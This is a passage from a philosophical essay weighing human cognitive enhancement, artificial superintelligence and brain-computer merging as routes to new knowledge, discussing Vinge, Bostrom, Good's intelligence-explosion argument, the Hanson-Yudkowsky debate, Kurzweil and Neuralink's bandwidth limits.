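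Torres's advice about how philosophers should spend their time is less convincing. Few of them know how to develop a drug or edit a gene. A philosopher who gave up ethics to promote enhancement would abandon work that even McGinn considers possible, and might not bring the technology any closer.

### Would a better mind have new thoughts?

Davidson's position threatens inflationism more directly, because it implies that even a better philosopher could have no thoughts that are in principle beyond us. He argued that we cannot make sense of a conceptual scheme wholly different from our own. People with such a scheme would need a language that nobody could translate into ours, and he held that all languages can be translated into one another.

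Walker replies that Davidson explicitly set aside translation that works in only one direction. An adult can express everything a five-year-old says, but not the reverse. A far more intelligent being might stand to us as the adult does to the child. Even if all languages are translatable, such beings might communicate by some means other than language. Vervet monkeys use different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, which carry information without being a language in Davidson's sense. Walker imagines a "hyperlanguage" as far beyond our languages as they are beyond the monkeys' calls.

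Walker's comparison with children helps his case less than it seems to, because children grow up and learn what the adults were saying. That is compatible with Deutsch's view that people can eventually understand anything. The monkeys are a better example because they never catch up, but they show only that one species can be unable to understand another's thoughts, not that there are thoughts humans can't understand. Walker claims only that Davidson's argument is incomplete, and he is right about that.

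If there are thoughts that we cannot have, an enhanced human might still be unable to have them. Vinge's doubt about the speeded-up dog applies equally to a person given a faster brain and a perfect memory. Walker's best evidence on the other side is our own evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew, and their descendants discovered quantum physics, which no chimpanzee will ever understand. But those brains were also reorganised as they grew. Walker mentions the development of the neocortex and the greater division of labour between the hemispheres. We can't tell from this one case how much of the difference is due to size. His rats wouldn't settle the matter either, because a rat could learn mazes twice as fast without having any new concepts.

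Greater mental capacity might sometimes be enough without new concepts. To illustrate a truth beyond human thought, Walker imagines that the correct theory of the universe contains 10<sup>54</sup> starting conditions, each of which takes at least 10<sup>54</sup> bits to describe. The total, at least 10<sup>108</sup> bits, is far more than any brain could store, however much it was enlarged. If the numbers were smaller, the theory could still be too long for us, but someone with a better memory could grasp it while thinking in the same way as we do. The case for enhancement is therefore stronger for problems with too many parts to hold in mind at once than for problems that need a new kind of idea.

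### From better minds to better human minds

Walker's argument does not require the better philosophers to be human. He counts future supercomputers among his "super-intelligent beings", and he reports the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecast that robots would match or surpass human intelligence by about 2040. Torres likewise allowed in 2014 that the superintelligence might be "a wholly artificial machine".

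The most recent version of the proposal also leaves open the choice between enhancing humans and building AI. Al-Rodhan (2022), in *Transdisciplinarity, neuro-techno-philosophy, and the future of philosophy*, starts from neurophilosophy, which uses findings about the brain to address philosophical questions. He wants philosophers and scientists to also study how technology will change the human mind, a field he calls neuro-techno-philosophy. The changes would affect both what philosophers study and who the philosophers are. Al-Rodhan expects enhanced humans, whom he calls "transphilosophers", to work alongside artificial philosophers, and he thinks either might solve problems in ways we cannot yet imagine.

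The transhumanist conclusion also depends on the premise that improving human beings is easier than building a better mind from scratch, or preferable for some other reason.

### The easier road

Vinge thought enhancing human intelligence would be easier than building an equally capable machine, because humans are already intelligent and so "the hardest development problems have already been solved". To build such a machine, he thought, engineers would have to work out what human beings really are and then reproduce all of it. He mentioned a speculative precedent, the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's idea that biological life began as an accessory to more primitive life based on growing crystals. The precedent is not reassuring, because humans correspond to the crystal-based life, which in Cairns-Smith's account was eventually displaced.

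Vinge also proposed developing displays and controls that would let people use intuition to guide hill-climbing, a method in which a computer looks for the best solution to a problem by making one small improvement after another. Hill-climbing can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists. He also suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, in the hope that competition would improve the teams as it had improved chess programs. For groups, he recommended computer networks that would make a team more effective than its members, partly by separating each member's expertise from their ego.

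These projects give people better tools without changing their brains, which Vinge still counted as amplification. He believed that in 1993 someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. He also considered more invasive methods, including experiments that would connect the developing brains of animal embryos to simulated neural structures, but did not expect them to succeed soon.

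Progress in AI has since made Vinge's forecast out of date. No drug, gene or implant has enabled anyone to settle, unaided, the kind of mathematical questions that AI systems now settle. Vinge was right that evolution had solved the hardest problems, but its solutions came without an explanation of how they work. Redesigning a brain requires understanding a good deal about how it works, and the builders of AI turned out not to need that understanding.

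A defender of Vinge could answer that people use these AI systems, so the systems' success is also a success for amplification. Vinge did expect progress in each field to help the other. But if the machine does the part of the work that the person could not do, the person is amplified only in the sense that anyone with a brilliant colleague is. This kind of amplification also requires AI to be developed first, so it cannot be the easier route to a greater mind.

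Duarte Arias (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial, superinteligencia y mejora cognitiva*, goes further and denies that such tools could ever make people superhuman. He accepts that AI enhances human thinking by restoring some abilities and raising particular ones, in some cases beyond human limits, and he says this requires neither a singularity nor a machine with general intelligence. But he argues that these gains do not become part of what a human being is. A superhuman stage would need a radical change in the quality of experience itself, not only faster information processing.

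He also argues that AI is unlikely to reach general intelligence, relying on John Searle, Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus. Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese but follows a rule book so well that their written replies look fluent. He concluded that a computer program could likewise manipulate symbols without understanding them. This bears on whether a machine knows anything, but a proof can be correct even if the machine that produced it understood nothing. Penrose appealed to Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, and argued that mathematicians can see truths that such a system would miss. The usual reply is that they can see this only if they know the system is consistent, and nobody can be sure that their own reasoning is. Dreyfus's objections date from 1967. Duarte Arias finished his paper in 2024, when he could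 still describe the leading language models as good at specific tasks, and AI has changed a great deal since.

His point about experience does not depend on these arguments, but it seems too strict as a test for new knowledge. A biologist could work out why a cancer spreads without any change in how she experiences red or pain. The test is more plausible for consciousness, because there we want to explain our own experience. In that case Duarte Arias gives transhumanists a reason to alter the brain as well as its tools, although he doesn't show that altering it would work.

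### Knowledge that stays with us

Someone who thinks AI would bring the leap in knowledge sooner might still prefer to enhance humans. If a machine solved the problem of consciousness, it might be able to give us only the answer, whereas an enhanced philosopher would understand that answer. Vinge also hoped that if humans became their own successors, their knowledge of their roots would temper any injustice.

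Bostrom imagines everyone alive being killed painlessly and immediately replaced by six billion very similar people. He thinks we should strongly resist this because human beings are not disposable. For much the same reason, he wants as many living people as possible to have the chance to become posthuman, and would be dissatisfied if posthumans simply replaced us.

Some kinds of enhancement don't meet this standard. *Homo bigheadus* would begin as an engineered embryo, so no living philosopher would become wiser. Walker calls such beings "our transcendent children" and wonders what would happen if they turned on us. Everyone else would have to accept their discoveries on trust, much as we might have to accept a machine's. Drugs and implants come closer to meeting the standard because adults could use them.

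More powerful enhancement also makes continuity harder to keep. Al-Rodhan warns that artificial minds or "strikingly altered transhumans" might fail to answer our questions about the good, the true and the beautiful if their ideas of these had nothing in common with ours. A modest enhancement would leave people recognisably themselves but might not give them any new concepts, while a radical one might give them those concepts but end their interest in our questions, even if they were still the same people.

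A greater mind is not safe just because it is human, either. Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building AI, but he was disappointed. He feared that it would create "a rather sinister elite" of people who had evolved to treat competition as deadly. He thought a creature built from scratch might be much more benign.

### Choice

Bostrom would let individuals choose whether and how to enhance themselves, because people disagree about what would improve them and some would rather stay as they are. He wants wide access to enhancement because it is fairer and because people might then explore more of the possible ways of being posthuman. The second reason matters for knowledge, since people enhanced in many different ways would probably notice more than people all enhanced in the same way. He also wants enhancement to arrive quickly, because about 150,000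 people die every day without having had access to it.

Bostrom's commitment to choice is a moral principle separate from inflationism. Walker includes selective breeding among the ways to produce greater intelligence, and calculates that there would have been time for 75 generations if people had adopted Plato's plan for breeding the best humans. A state that carried out the plan might get better philosophers, but Bostrom would reject it. Genetic enhancement strains his commitment to choice even when no government is involved, because the parents choose and the child lives with the result.

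Enhancement does not clearly give people more choice than AI does, either. People can consult a more intelligent machine without altering themselves, but they may have to accept enhancement if their competitors are enhanced. Francis Fukuyama, whose objections Al-Rodhan discusses, argues that equal rights depend on our belonging to one recognisable human kind, and that enhanced people might claim more rights than everyone else. Wide access to enhancement would reduce this danger, but it would not protect people who refused it.

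Al-Rodhan doubts that societies could refuse enhancement. He believes that people are driven mainly by power, profit, pleasure, pride and permanence, and that since enhancement promises more of all five, the only questions are when and how it will come and what people will have to give up for it. This conclusion is hasty, because people have wanted permanence for thousands of years without obtaining it. But he may well be right that societies could not refuse an effective enhancement if one became available. Even if employers and universities never required it, people might find that they could not get a job or a university place without it.

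## The case for building an artificial mind

Someone who wants only new knowledge could leave human brains as they are and build a machine to make the discoveries. To defend this choice, supporters of AI have to show that a machine could discover what unenhanced humans can't, and that building one would be no harder than enhancing a human to do the same.

### Minds with concepts we lack

In the 2014 essay on philosophy, Torres gave an argument for superintelligence that works as well for a machine as for an enhanced human:

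1. Whether a question is a problem or a mystery depends on the type of mind that asks it.
2. A superintelligence could have a different type of mind from ours.
3. It could therefore have concepts that are permanently unavailable to us, and use them to answer questions that defeat us.
4. Even without new kinds of thought, it could remember everything humanity has recorded as knowledge.
5. A mind with both advantages could see how everything fits together and solve the oldest philosophical questions, and there may be no other way to solve them.

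Torres identifies one advantage the machine would have over the cyborg. Signals between the machine's components would travel at roughly the speed of light, so it would have time to think through everything it remembered.

The fourth step has held up well, since machines with some knowledge of every subject now exist. Companies train language models on more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes. The models don't retain all of it accurately, and some knowledge, such as how a skilled experimenter gets an instrument to work, may never have been written down.

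The third step is weaker, because a different mind may be just as limited as ours, or more limited, as a bat's is. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter on AI and global risk, describes a map of all possible minds on which humans occupy one tiny circle. He writes that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. If there are so many possible minds, some probably have the concepts a theory of consciousness requires. But most presumably don't, and engineers would have to find a suitable one without knowing which concepts to look for.

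McGinn's imaginary beings, who cannot conceive of a gap inside a rock, could build many machines and keep whichever best predicted how rocks split. This would work less well for free will, because philosophers don't agree on what a successful theory of it would predict.

Today's AI systems may also inherit human concepts and their limits, because companies train them on human writing. For example, a machine that learned only from books by McGinn's beings might never arrive at the idea of a gap.

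But human scientists also learn from earlier human writing, and physicists still came up with quantum mechanics, which was in none of their textbooks. Engineers can also train a system on measurements, or reward it for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and beat one of the strongest chess programs of the time. A machine trained in these ways can have ideas that no human has had. AlphaZero's success at chess does not show whether a machine could also have ideas that no human can have. If Deutsch is right, there are no such ideas, and a machine would need only more speed and memory to get ahead of us.

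Torres also moves quickly from what a machine could discover to what it would discover. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but it might not want to, so the future won't necessarily be full of them. Similarly, a machine able to explain consciousness would do so only if its makers had given it aims that led it to try, whereas an enhanced philosopher would at least start out wanting to explain it.

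### Good's intelligence explosion

Torres's argument requires a superintelligence but doesn't explain how people who are less intelligent could make one. The best-known answer, that they need only make the first and leave the rest to it, comes from Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good had worked on early computer designs with Alan Turing, and his paper begins by declaring that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. He argued that:

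1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

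Defining an ultraintelligent machine doesn't show that one is possible, so the argument applies only once somebody has built one. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

His second premise treats design as purely intellectual, but designing a new AI system also takes chips, electricity and experiments, which a very clever mind might lack. *SRG 4*, the notes and comments of an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of a wasp that could be far superior to other wasps in everything wasps do with their minds and still be unable to build a simple computer.

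The third step follows if the machine is better at design than the people who made it. It could then design a better machine than any they could design, and therefore one better than itself. But Good's definition compares the machine with any single human, and thousands of people contribute to a modern AI system. A machine that surpassed each of them might still be less capable than all of them together. Its owners could probably make up the difference by running thousands of copies of it.

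The fourth step needs an extra premise. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 units better on some scale of intelligence, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. The gains are then 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the total improvement never reaches 20 units. The missing premise, which the philosopher David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in a system's intelligence must yield an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design (quoted in Yudkowsky, 2013, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*).

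Good's "unquestionably" is therefore too strong. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, which defends Good, quotes the futurist Anders Sandberg, who was surprised by how confident some people at a workshop were about the speed of self-improvement. Yudkowsky cites a 2010 survey in which Sandberg found a "notable lack of models" of how an explosion could occur.

Good's argument doesn't require the first mind to be a machine. One member of the reading group replaced "machine" with "person" throughout and asked whether it still worked. An ultraintelligent person would be better than anyone else at improving people, and so could produce even better people, who could do the same. Most replies were that this works about as well as the original. But if the improvements were genetic, each generation would need about twenty years to grow up before it could do research, so five generations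 would take a century. Software has no such delay, so it is much easier to imagine machines improving as Vinge expected, with each round taking less time than the last.

### Advantages of machines over brains

A mind that thought 1,000 times faster than a person could do just over 19 years' worth of human thinking in a week, which is about the time between starting school and finishing a doctorate. It would do the thinking of a 40-year career in about two weeks.

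In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that preceded his book of the same name, Bostrom (2009) writes that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. At that rate, a week would contain about 19,000 years of thought, more than three times as long as people have been writing.

However, faster components do not guarantee a faster mind, because a biological neuron may do a more complicated calculation than an artificial one. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where a minority of participants thought single neurons might be far more capable than most people believed. If so, the computers of the time could have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. If it takes thousands of artificial neurons to do the work of one biological neuron, engineers must either build a much larger machine or accept a slower mind.

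The hardware for an artificial mind can be larger than a human brain, which has to fit inside a skull. A data centre can fill several buildings, and its owners can add another. They can also add memory without disturbing the information already stored.

Copying may matter more for research than speed or size. Human experts spend decades acquiring their knowledge, and most of it is lost when they die, whereas a copied machine starts with everything the original had learned. Jones's burden of knowledge would be far lighter for researchers who didn't need those decades of training. But a thousand copies would share blind spots, and might overlook something that one of a thousand different people would notice.

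Bostrom thought that better architectures and learning algorithms, though harder to predict, might be even more important. People can change a machine's design in ways they can't change a brain's, and the machine might be able to change its own design too. Yudkowsky put most weight on this last possibility. Humans have used their discoveries to make better tools, schools and laboratories, but they have never been able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve their neural circuits.

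Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter also explains why the brain is so hard to redesign, although he was making a different point. Once other genes depend on a gene, it can hardly change without breaking them. Some of the genes that lay out the body are nearly the same in humans and fruit flies, and a mutation in one of them can produce a fly embryo without a head. An engineer who wanted to change the brain's basic plan would face the same problem and would be risking a person's life.

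Research on machines is also easier to carry out. In an interview with Gizmodo (2016), a futurist guessed that AI would arrive before serious intelligence amplification, because researchers can develop it "on paper and in code". To amplify a person's intelligence substantially, he thought, surgeons would have to implant experimental devices that might cause seizures, insanity or death, and most of the useful research would be illegal. He thought both technologies might not arrive until the 2060s or later, which now looks far too late for AI. His reason for expecting AI first was sound, though, because a failed training run wastes money rather than endangering a patient's life.

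The way AI developed has weakened the argument from editing, though. In 2006 Yudkowsky compared some early researchers' faith in neural networks to alchemy, because they expected intelligence from systems they didn't understand. Today's leading systems are neural networks, and their makers still understand them only in part. Anyone with access to such a network can change any number in it, but it is hard to find the changes that would make it more intelligent. An AI system trying to improve AI therefore works much as human researchers do, by writing code, running experiments and training a successor. This takes much longer than editing itself directly would, but much less time than raising a child.

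### Five routes to superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book compares the artificial route with four others. One of these, whole brain emulation, starts from a human being but produces software. His 2009 essay describes the process: technicians would scan slices of a brain, build a detailed three-dimensional map of its neurons and their connections from the images, and run the map on a computer with models of how the parts behave. The table gives his assessment of each route, as summarised in *SRG 4*, and a reason why that route might still end in a machine.

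| Route | Bostrom's assessment | Why it might end in a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | The path is less clear than for the others and may include sudden jumps | The result is a machine from the start |
| Whole brain emulation | Likely to succeed after enough gradual progress | The emulated mind runs on a computer, where people could speed it up, copy it and alter it |
| Biological enhancement | Likely to succeed after enough gradual progress | More intelligent people would be better at AI research |
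| Brain-computer interfaces | Unlikely to produce superintelligence | The computer could do most of the extra thinking |
| Networks and organisations | Already improving gradually, and might become superintelligent | Groups could give more and more of their work to AI |

Bostrom concluded that most of the routes probably lead to machine superintelligence in the end. He also thought genetic methods might produce a population whose average member was more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. But these people would still have brains that ran at biological speed and couldn't be copied, so they would probably build minds without those limits.

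Bostrom also argued that having several routes makes it more likely that one of them will lead to superintelligence. One member of the reading group objected that only digital minds had a realistic chance of far exceeding anything that exists now, and that the routes were not independent. Another replied that an organisation of humans and steadily improving AI would have no upper limit. A third pointed out that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI, which rather supports Bostrom's conclusion.

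In 2009 Bostrom thought approaches that imitate the brain were more certain to succeed, because engineers could copy, piece by piece, the one system already known to be intelligent. He added that an unnatural or hybrid approach might succeed sooner. The systems that now do advanced mathematics and write software are such hybrids. Their artificial neurons were partly inspired by biology, but engineers didn't have to map a human brain to build the systems.

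### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one machine and its makers could suddenly improve far beyond everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts the two wrote on the subject in late 2008. "Foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to spend millions on a set of tools that help improve one another, and to keep the results to itself until it is productive enough to dominate most industries. Tools do improve one another, but bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. Hanson counted at most three in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what evidence would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of causing another.

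The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closer to carrying out this plan than anyone else Hanson knew of. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build rapidly improving tools for thinking. After years of work, his team showed the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. The team was decades ahead of others, but it did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought the team fell short because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why this would not also apply to a small team with an AI.

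Hanson has predicted that an economy of emulated brains would double in size every year or even every month. But he objects to the idea of a local explosion, because he expects the gains to be spread across the whole economy, with no single project far ahead.

Yudkowsky replied in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* by asking how much improvement a mind gets in return for using its intelligence to become more intelligent. His example was the first human-made nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction's growth depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. A reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If k had been 1.0006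 without counting the late neutrons, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky used the example to show how much can depend on a small difference in the rate of return, without claiming that minds behave like uranium.

He then described three possibilities for AI. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1 because each further gain in performance requires exponentially more computing. If a mind does a million units of work on itself and the return is the base-10 logarithm of that number, it gains 6 units. If it reinvests those, its next return is the logarithm of 1,000,006, or about 6.0000026. Further rounds add almost nothing. Under these conditions, millions of copies of a genius such as John von Neumann would achieve little more than one copy would.

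In an "intelligence combustion", a scenario Yudkowsky attributed roughly to Hanson, k is slightly above 1. AI systems gradually take over more of the world's mental work, and growth speeds up everywhere. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1, and the first system to cross the threshold pulls far ahead by rewriting its software or getting more computers.

One of Yudkowsky's two arguments for an intelligence explosion came from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improvements in intelligence do not seem to have become exponentially harder. He admitted that this was "incredibly oversimplified". It is also weak evidence about engineering, because different things may be difficult for natural selection and for a computer scientist.

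His other reason was that all the economic growth Hanson used as a guide came from people whose brains stayed the same. That also explains Engelbart's failure, because better tools did not give his team better brains for designing the next ones. This reason is stronger. It shows that past human growth may be a poor guide to minds that can improve themselves, but it does not show how large the returns to self-improvement will be. In 1998, a correspondent on the Extropians' mailing list asked Yudkowsky why a lone AI should find a long series of easy improvements when economies and other growing systems had not. He answered that the history of AI had been one of breakthroughs and bottlenecks, but that does not settle how many breakthroughs remain.

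Events have since favoured Hanson on one point. In *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), Hanson describes a local explosion as starting with a small team whose resources are tiny on a global scale. The leading AI companies, by contrast, depend on enormous supplies of chips, electricity and human writing, and several of them are close rivals.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes how AI systems might set off runaway progress by improving software alone, by improving software and chip designs, or by also improving the factories that make the chips. If better software were not enough, adding better chip designs or factories might be, though this would presumably take longer.

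Diminishing returns would not necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability takes twice as much research as the last, and the first takes a year. If each doubling also lets AI systems do twice as much research per month, every doubling takes a year and progress is steady. If it lets them do three times as much, the second doubling takes eight months and the third just over five, and an unlimited number of doublings would fit within three years unless something else stopped them. If it lets them do only one and a half times as much, progress slows down, with the second doubling taking sixteen months and the third more than twenty-one. Chip research became much harder with every doubling, but progress kept up because the number of researchers grew. AI companies can add researchers by copying them, but the copies would need chips for their experiments,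 and chips cannot be copied like software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from the available evidence that automated research could overcome diminishing returns, but does not claim that it will.

AI systems already help to design their successors. In March 2025, according to Forethought, companies were using them to write code, analyse research papers and generate training data, although the systems still struggled with longer and less well-defined tasks. We cannot infer from this whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

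Artificial minds could bring a leap in knowledge even without an intelligence explosion. In the combustion scenario, the world would still gain a growing population of researchers who think quickly and never have to start from nothing. A complete fizzle would prevent this, but it would not strengthen the case for transhumanism. In Yudkowsky's version, attempts to raise human intelligence with genes, drugs and implants also fail, because most intelligence turns out to be impossible to reproduce or not worth the cost.

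## The case for merging people with machines

Some futurists think nobody will have to choose between enhanced people and artificial minds, because the two will become one system. Silicon Valley calls this event the Merge, as Vance explains in *The Merge*. A merged thinker would have a machine's speed and memory while still being a person who cared about the answers and could understand them.

### Kurzweil's version

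Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known account in *The Singularity Is Near*. He started from what he calls the law of accelerating returns: people use each generation of information technology to build the next, so its power for a given price grows exponentially. He expected the same of brain scanning and of nanotechnology, the engineering of machines on the scale of molecules. From there the merger proceeds in four steps:

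1. By 2029 a computer passes the Turing test, in which judges exchanging written messages with a person and a machine cannot tell which is which.
2. Robots the size of blood cells, called nanobots, travel through the brain's capillaries and exchange signals with its neurons, so nobody needs surgery.
3. The artificial part of each person's thinking keeps growing exponentially while the biological part stays the same, and before long it does most of the work.
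4. By about 2045 this combined intelligence has grown so far that human life changes irreversibly.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the dates 2029 and 2045 and expected nanobots to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, to computers during the 2030s. In his theory, the neocortex is a hierarchy whose lower levels recognise simple patterns, such as the edge of a letter, and higher levels abstract ones, such as irony. Our ancestors gained more neocortex and went on to invent language and science. Kurzweil thinks that extra levels running on distant computers would let us form ideas as far beyond our present ones as language and science were beyond our ancestors' earlier ideas, and that our intelligence will have grown a millionfold by 2045.

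This is a claim about strong superintelligence, since the extra levels are supposed to supply new concepts as well as speed. Like Walker's argument for a bigger brain, it relies on the single case of human evolution, which cannot show that extra levels would be enough.

Kurzweil's forecasts for machines have also been much more accurate than his forecasts for brains. AI has progressed roughly on his timetable, but nobody has put a working nanobot into a human brain. Engineers would need more than cheaper computing to build one that could sit beside a neuron for years without harming it.

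### Keeping up with AI

Elon Musk argues for a merger because he fears that people will otherwise be left behind. He founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from a brain or write signals into it. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him as saying that Neuralink's long-term purpose is to let people live in symbiosis with AI, and that the obstacle is bandwidth: "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." He reasons that if machines think ever faster while people still type, people will have less and less influence over what happens.

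OpenAI made a gentler case in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), which announced its stake in a start-up co-founded by its chief executive, Sam Altman. The company argued that technology becomes more useful whenever people gain a more direct way to express what they want, and that brain-computer interfaces will let anyone work with AI seamlessly. That could well be true without the interfaces making anyone more intelligent, just as the mouse made computers far easier to use without making people think faster.

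### Bostrom's objections

In his 2014 book, Nick Bostrom gave four reasons to doubt that brain-computer interfaces would lead to superintelligence. One was the risk of surgery, since implants can cause infection and bleeding, and electrodes can move out of place. He cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than other patients on tests of verbal fluency, attention and verbal memory. Someone with a severe disability might accept such risks, but a healthy person would want a very large benefit.

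The record since then is better than Bostrom might have feared. Neuralink reported no serious harm from the device among its first 21 participants, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026), although some electrode threads in the first participant's brain pulled back after the operation. But these patients had a great deal to gain, and his point was that healthy people so far do not.

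He also thought the senses were hard to improve on as a way to get information into the brain. The retina sends nearly 10 million bits per second to a large region of the brain that is already good at interpreting them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. They write that screens already send information from the internet into the brain.

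Sending more data into the brain would not help if the rest of the brain could not process it fast enough. Engineers would then have to upgrade nearly all the parts that interpret the data. Bostrom observed that this amounts to building an artificial mind, with the extra work of installing it in a skull.

His remaining objection concerned "downloading" knowledge from one brain to another. *SRG 4* summarises it as the problem that brains have no standard format for concepts. Two computers can open the same document because programmers agreed on how to store it, but two people who know what a whale is have stored that knowledge in different patterns of connections. Skills are even harder to transfer. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives the example of copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else. The copied pattern would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles,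 sense of touch and habits of correcting mistakes, all at once.

A common format may not be necessary, because software can learn the format of one particular brain. Present implants work this way, with a program that trains on a user's signals until it can identify which movement or word the user intends. The user can correct such a program when it types the wrong letter, but it is much less clear how anyone would check that a program had written the concept of a whale into the right connections. Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that if scientists began to decode how brains store thoughts, AI researchers might use the half-finished results before anyone had built a better interface.

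Their main objection is about timing. They compare a contest between enhanced humans and superintelligence to one between cyborg horses built with 1908 technology and the Model T, which Ford introduced that year. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but engineers would learn to build the car long before they could build the horse.

A defender of merging could reply that people need not compete with AI, because they would be joined to it. Whenever AI improved, the merged person would improve too. This works only as long as the human part has something to contribute. Vinge suggested that people and computers play chess as teams. For some years such teams could beat the best programs playing alone, but the programs kept improving until a human partner added almost nothing.

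### The speed of thought

The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister tried to measure how much information, in bits, the human part could contribute. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. They counted only choices that affect the result of a task, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder does not.

A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Slow fingers do not seem to be the cause of this low rate, because people memorising a Rubik's cube for blindfold speedcubing hardly need to move and take in information at a similar rate. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so a record holder who memorised one in 5.5 seconds took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second.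 The senses, by comparison, collect around a billion bits per second.

The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. The rates that Zheng and Meister collected run from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. They list 13 for listening to English and 39 for speech in 17 languages. People can generally follow speech as fast as others produce it, so some of the variation must come from how researchers count. All of these rates are far below those of a computer network.

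In his 1993 essay, Vinge thought a link into the brain carrying 100 bits per second was feasible and would be very useful to people disabled by strokes. A link to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but engineers would first need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. The table applies these rates to a book of 100,000 words, which contains 500,000 bits at five characters a word and one bit a character.

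| Channel | Bits per second | Time for the whole book |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and Meister's estimate for human thought | 10 | About 14 hours |
| Reading, by Zheng and Meister's figures | 28 to 45 | 3 to 5 hours |
| Vinge's simple neural link | 100 | 83 minutes |
| Vinge's optic link | 1,000,000 | Half a second |

The optic link would deliver the book in half a second, but its user would need nearly three hours to take it in, even at 50 bits per second, the top of Zheng and Meister's range. A quick reader already takes about that long. Until she finished, the book would be in a memory store that she could consult, just as she can now consult a book on her phone.

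A faster link out of the brain would help a little more. If a physicist spends 50 minutes of every hour thinking and 10 minutes typing, a perfect interface that wrote down her thoughts as they came would save the 10 minutes and let her get 20 per cent more done. To gain more than that, she would have to think faster. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of his implant, because they predict that he would communicate with his computer through the implant at about 10 bits per second.

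### What defenders answer

Matt Angle, whose company Paradromics makes brain implants, largely accepts the numbers. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he argues that a device needs to record in fine detail even if the message it extracts is short, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a few characters on a number plate. He also argues that people want more from their bodies than the ability to make choices. In a fairground game he imagines, a player throws a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and into the right hoop on seeing a dog, so each throw expresses one bit. A paralysed player could get the same score by saying "left" or "right" to a robot, but would miss what makes the game fun. Angle's arguments are a good reason to build better implants for people who have lost movement or sight, but they give no reason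 to expect an implant to make anyone think faster.

Jiang is slightly more hopeful. All these measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so the brain might form plans or meanings faster than the body can express them, and only experiments can show whether it does. Jiang expects real but diminishing gains, because people have to choose what they mean to express. A speech implant must distinguish words its user wants to say from words the user is only reading, imagining or deciding not to say. A device that reads more of the brain also picks up more that the user never meant to send.

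A better answer to Zheng and Meister is that their measure leaves out most of what thinking involves. A mathematician who works for a year and then announces that a conjecture is false has communicated one bit, but she has done far more than one bit's worth of thinking. Low rates of choice are strong evidence that faster connections to the brain would achieve little, but weak evidence about what would happen if the brain had more machinery to think with. Kurzweil proposes adding that machinery, so the objection weakens his case for a merger less than it weakens Musk's.

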